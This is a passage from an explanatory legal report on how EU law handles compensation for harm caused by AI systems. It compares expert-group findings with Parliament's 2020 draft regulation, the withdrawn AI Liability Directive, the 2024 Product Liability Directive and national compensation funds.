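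The group cited option (b) in support of its own backstop fund. Paragraph 58 would have been a better reference, because option (b) says a fund should do more than act as a backstop. Option (c) departs further from the group's scheme, since it would give operators limited liability in return for their contributions. If a company's liability ended at €100,000, the pedestrian would need the fund for the other half of her loss even though the company could afford to pay. Elsewhere in the resolution, members of Parliament opposed limiting damages for injury on the sole ground that a robot caused it, so the option may have been meant mainly for property.

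The group cited a plan by the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin as an academic example of a wider fund. Their paper, *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, proposes that manufacturers of highly automated vehicles finance a fund for the injuries those vehicles cause. Injured people would not have to prove negligence or a defect, so they would avoid most of the arguments about software that worry the expert group. But the plan suits a technology with a few large manufacturers better than it suits AI in general.

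Later proposals rely more heavily on the claim that liability law cannot cope with AI. Tran's *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025) is about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision while regulators relax some of the rules. Companies usually remain liable for harm to others during these tests. But victims often prove fault by showing that a company broke a rule, and they cannot do this if regulators have suspended that rule. Tran also objects to strict liability for developers who cannot foresee or control how their systems behave, fearing it would drive small companies out of the market.

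Tran proposes a state-backed, no-fault compensation scheme modelled on those for people injured by vaccines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, such schemes expanded from 28 national programmes in December 2019 to cover more than 130 countries two years later. A government that promotes vaccination accepts that a few people will be hurt and compensates them. Tran argues that a government that designs and supervises experiments with AI has a similar responsibility. The scheme would operate alongside strict liability.

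The expert group's proposals answer part of Tran's argument. The rules on missing logs and on the burden of proof are meant for victims who cannot see inside a system, and a strictly liable operator pays even if no rule was broken. But finding [24], which shifts the burden of proof when someone breaches a safety rule, does not help a victim if the rule did not apply during the test. Tran's argument is strongest on this point, because the state itself has taken away one of the victim's means of proof.

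A no-fault fund also solves less of the problem than its supporters suggest. Its administrators need not establish who was careless, but they still have to decide whether an AI system caused the harm. In the expert group's example of the silent smoke detector, that might require the same expensive analysis of the code. Tran also wants the state to share responsibility for discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. These harms may affect millions of people slightly, and it is hard to see how administrators would value each person's claim.

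The strongest reason to prefer liability is its effect on incentives. Suppose that 1,000 robot operators each pay €200 into a fund, which pays the pedestrian's €200,000 claim. The operator whose carelessness caused the accident has paid no more than the careful ones. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) warns that developers may then spend too little on safety. If membership is voluntary, the safest companies may also leave to avoid subsidising the others, raising the cost for those that remain.

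Charging riskier companies more would help, but Haykel notes that the accident data needed to set contributions do not yet exist. The expert group had raised the same problem for insurers, so replacing insurance with a fund does not solve it. Haykel suggests a national system for reporting AI incidents and trial schemes for narrow uses, such as AI agents that handle payments. He also points to the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims promptly when the responsible party cannot or will not pay, then pursues that party for the money. Article 10 allows the same sequence, so a backstop fund need not weaken incentives much.

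Tran replies that compensating victims and deterring carelessness are separate aims, which the law can pursue by different means. This is convincing for the pedestrian whom nobody is liable to compensate. No operator or producer would have paid her anyway, so a fund for people in her position removes no existing incentive to be careful. Li and colleagues' suggestion that legislators deal with unpredictable harm outside liability law would lead to a similar fund. But someone has to establish that nobody is liable, which could mean years of litigation before she receives anything. A fund could avoid this by paying her first and seeking recourse afterwards, as Article 10 allows, but it would have to bear the cost itself whenever nobody turned out to be liable.

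## What EU law took from the report, 2020 to 2026

The expert group could only advise, so its findings gave injured people no new rights until legislators acted on them. The first response was the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution of 20 October 2020 with a full draft regulation attached. It could only ask the Commission to propose the law, because Parliament cannot propose most EU legislation itself.

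### Parliament's draft regulation

Parliament adopted the group's concept of the operator almost word for word, including the split between frontend and backend operators. Under its proposal, operators of "high-risk" AI systems would be strictly liable. An annex would list those systems, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. The list addresses much of Bertolini and Episcopo's complaint that people might not know which standard of liability applied until a judge decided. But Parliament also wanted strict liability for systems that had not yet been assessed, if they had repeatedly caused serious harm. If the Commission then listed such a system, the listing would apply retroactively from the first serious incident.

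Operators of all other AI systems would be liable for fault, which courts would presume. To escape liability, an operator would have to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates, much as finding [16] requires. Parliament shifted the burden of proof in every case, whereas finding [27] would shift it only if fault was disproportionately difficult or expensive to prove.

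Parliament departed from finding [11] by making all operators jointly liable, not just the one with the most control. Suppose a retailer has 30 per cent of the control over a delivery robot, and a software company that did not produce the robot has the other 70 per cent. A pedestrian who loses €200,000 could claim all of it from the retailer, which could then recover €140,000 from the software company. If the software company were bankrupt, the retailer would bear that loss instead of the pedestrian. The rule also addresses part of Li and colleagues' objection, since both companies would have a reason to prevent accidents.

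The European Parliament dropped its 2017 idea of legal personality for AI and agreed with the expert group that it was unnecessary. It reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. If nobody can trace the harm to a particular decision, the law can hold liable everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk.

Every listed system would need liability insurance, whereas the group had advised legislators to check first whether insurance was necessary and available. Parliament also capped what operators owed, at €2 million for deaths and injuries from a single operation of a system, however many people it hurt. If a high-risk drone injured ten people, each with losses of €600,000, their losses would total €6 million. The cap would reduce each payment in proportion, to €200,000, and leave €4 million uncompensated. If a car had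 injured them instead, the €6.45 million minimum cover under EU motor insurance law would have been enough for all ten.

The victims could have claimed the rest from the producer if the drone was defective. It is less clear whether a careless operator would have had to pay more than the cap, because the draft preserved other claims, such as those under contracts and product liability rules, but did not mention general claims for fault.

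In paragraph 25, Parliament opposed an EU compensation mechanism "funded with public money" to fill gaps in insurance. But Recital 22 of the draft encouraged member states to set up special funds for a limited period in exceptional cases. Examples were an accident that harms many people and causes losses far above the cap, and harm from a system that was not yet on the high-risk list and therefore had no compulsory insurance.

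The expert group's backstop fund would not pay in either case, and Parliament's draft had no permanent fund of that kind. A pedestrian hit by a robot that drove away could have claimed from a fund only if her country had created one itself.

Parliament also differed from the group on hacking. Under Article 8(3), the operator of an unlisted system would have had to pay if the person who interfered with it was untraceable or had no money. The group's proposed cybercrime scheme would have made the state pay instead, and only for serious injuries. Under Parliament's rule, a pedestrian injured by a small hacked robot could have claimed her full €200,000 from the operator, including the cost of her broken laptop, and the operator would have had a reason to invest in security. But operators of unlisted systems would not have needed insurance, so she might not have been paid if the operator was bankrupt.

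Oddly, Article 8(3) covered only the less dangerous systems. Operators of high-risk systems could plead force majeure, and the draft did not settle whether hacking counted as force majeure.

### The Commission's proposal on proof

The European Commission replied in September 2022 with a much smaller proposal, the *AI Liability Directive*, which would make fault easier to prove in claims over AI without changing each country's definition of fault. The Commission described the expert group's work as the start of its preparations.

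The proposal relied on the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, which was still a draft. If a victim showed that her claim was plausible, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence, including records that the AI Act required. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that the defendant had breached its duty of care. This presumption is close to finding [22] on missing logs.

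A second rule concerned causation. Suppose a retailer breaches a legal duty by sending a delivery robot onto icy pavements, and the robot swerves into a pedestrian. She would have to prove that the retailer breached its duty and that the swerve injured her. If the breach was likely to have influenced the robot, the court would presume that the breach caused the swerve unless the retailer proved otherwise. For a system outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the presumption would apply only if the court found the link between the breach and the swerve excessively difficult for her to prove.

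Neither rule would help her if the retailer had done nothing wrong. The Commission had considered strict liability with compulsory insurance for some AI systems but postponed the decision to a later review. Most citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions that answered its consultation supported strict liability, while most businesses thought it disproportionate. The Commission argued that national legal traditions differed and that AI products capable of endangering the general public were not yet widely available. The proposal contained no compensation fund, and it did not need to give AI systems legal personality because it only adjusted claims against people and organisations.

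In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), Cristina Frattone supports the proposal's aim but finds serious loopholes in it. The proposal did not cover damage "caused by a human assessment" when the AI system had only given information or advice. This exception might apply when a doctor follows a wrong recommendation from diagnostic software, although people often accept such advice without checking it. Frattone suggests that courts could have narrowed the exception by asking how far the software had shaped the decision.

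### Why the Commission withdrew it

In 2024, the Commission's staff prepared a version of the proposal that took account of the final AI Act. The Council of the European Union sent it to the member states' delegations in *AI Liability Directive* (2024). On 11 February 2025, however, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it intended to withdraw the proposal. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October, in *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025).

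The Commission's stated reason was "No foreseeable agreement", and it added that it would consider another proposal or a different approach. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the cause was probably pressure from industry lobbyists. A technology industry association welcomed the decision, which also fitted the Commission's wider plan to simplify EU rules. Others suggested that the United States had influenced the decision, because Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris just before the announcement.

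Frattone thinks American opposition may have had some influence but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. EU countries have long struggled to agree on common liability rules, and some members of Parliament's consumer protection committee called this one "unnecessary and premature". The explanations are compatible, since lobbying and foreign pressure may be among the reasons governments did not agree. In his remarks to the IAPP, Voss did not identify a particular intervention that changed the Commission's mind.

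### The new Product Liability Directive

By then the EU had already changed the law for producers. On 23 October 2024, Parliament and the Council adopted *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces the Product Liability Directive of 1985 and puts many of the group's findings on producers into law.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) now expressly treats software as a product, in line with finding [13]. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

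The directive also follows finding [14] on updates. As long as a manufacturer controls a product's software, it is liable for defects that arise after sale, including those caused by a bad update or a missing safety update. It is not liable for defects caused by the owner's failure to install an update the manufacturer supplied.

The rules of proof would make it much easier for the owner of the expert group's silent smoke detector to win. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account that it failed to do so. A court must also presume a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. The owner might therefore not need to pay anyone to analyse the firmware.

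In less obvious cases, a victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order disclosure, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. If proof remains excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. An expert's estimate of a 60 per cent likelihood would probably be enough, even in countries that normally require near certainty.

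This is weaker than finding [15], under which the producer would have to prove there was no defect. The EU directive's preamble expressly avoids reversing the burden of proof. A victim who can show only a 25 per cent chance of a defect, as in the group's example of a delivery robot accident with several possible causes, would probably still lose against the manufacturer.

The directive partly matches finding [24], because courts presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety rules. It does not create the general duty to build in logging that the group wanted in finding [20]. But if another law requires logging and a product lacks the equipment for it, courts presume that the product is defective.

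The European Union directive departs most clearly from the report by keeping the development risk defence, which the group wanted to abolish for these technologies. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. The relevant period now includes the time when the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that keeps updating a robot also has to keep up with research. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence and may introduce new ones for specific categories of product, if the new laws are proportionate and serve the public interest.

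This leaves some uncertainty about AI that learns. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But the manufacturer might still argue that nobody could have discovered the particular defect, and courts will have to decide how far this defence applies.

The directive mostly does not cover operators. A company that supplies a car with continuous traffic data, which the expert group might have called a backend operator, can be liable for a defect in that service. The car's owner is not liable under the directive merely for running the car, and neither the owner nor the company is liable without a defect, so findings [9] to [11] have not been adopted. Only people and organisations can be liable, which is consistent with finding [8]. The directive does not require insurance.

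The 2024 Product Liability Directive helps some victims whom the group would have sent to a fund or a crime compensation scheme. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If she cannot identify any liable company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. If a hacker exploits a security flaw that makes a robot defective, the manufacturer owes full compensation even though the hacker contributed to the harm. National law may not cap that liability, so the ten people on the café terrace could each claim €600,000 from the manufacturer of a defective drone.

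### Compensation schemes under Article 8(5)

Article 8(5) of the European Union directive is the provision in these texts closest to finding [34]. It applies when victims of defective products get no compensation because nobody can be held liable, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states may then use existing national compensation schemes for particular sectors or create new ones, "preferably not funded by public revenue". The preamble lets each country choose between public and private funding.

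Article 8(5) goes further in one respect than the expert group, which recommended a fund only where insurance was compulsory. A scheme under the article could pay a pedestrian whose claim is against a bankrupt robot manufacturer, whether or not the manufacturer was legally required to have insurance. It could probably also pay her if the manufacturer avoided liability through the development risk defence, because the product would still be defective. But member states do not have to set up a scheme, and the article does not cover a pedestrian injured by a robot that had no defect. If the robot drove away before anyone could identify it, she would be covered only if she could somehow show that it was defective.

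### The position in December 2026

The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The original text applied the new rules "after 9 December" and the old rules to products from before that date, so neither set covered a product that first went on sale on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed "9" to "8", and the correction appeared in the Official Journal in May 2026.

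The 1985 directive will continue to apply for years. If a robot that went on sale in November 2026 injures someone in 2028 because of a faulty update, the victim generally has to rely on the old directive, under which courts assess the robot as it was when it entered the market. If the update substantially changed the robot, the new directive may apply, since its preamble treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

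The new directive leaves claims against operators to national law unless the operator also counts as a manufacturer or another liable company. It does not prevent a member state from making robot operators strictly liable, requiring them to buy insurance and setting up a backstop fund. In its 2022 proposal, the European Commission reported that the national AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal mentioned initiatives to clarify liability. It expected such initiatives to differ and warned that companies and victims could face 27 different liability regimes.

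The lawyer Peter Craddock told the IAPP that victims of AI discrimination, for instance, can still sue under national law, and that the differences between countries do not usually change the outcome much. Those differences matter more for physical injuries, where national rules on proof and on liability without fault can determine whether the victim receives anything.
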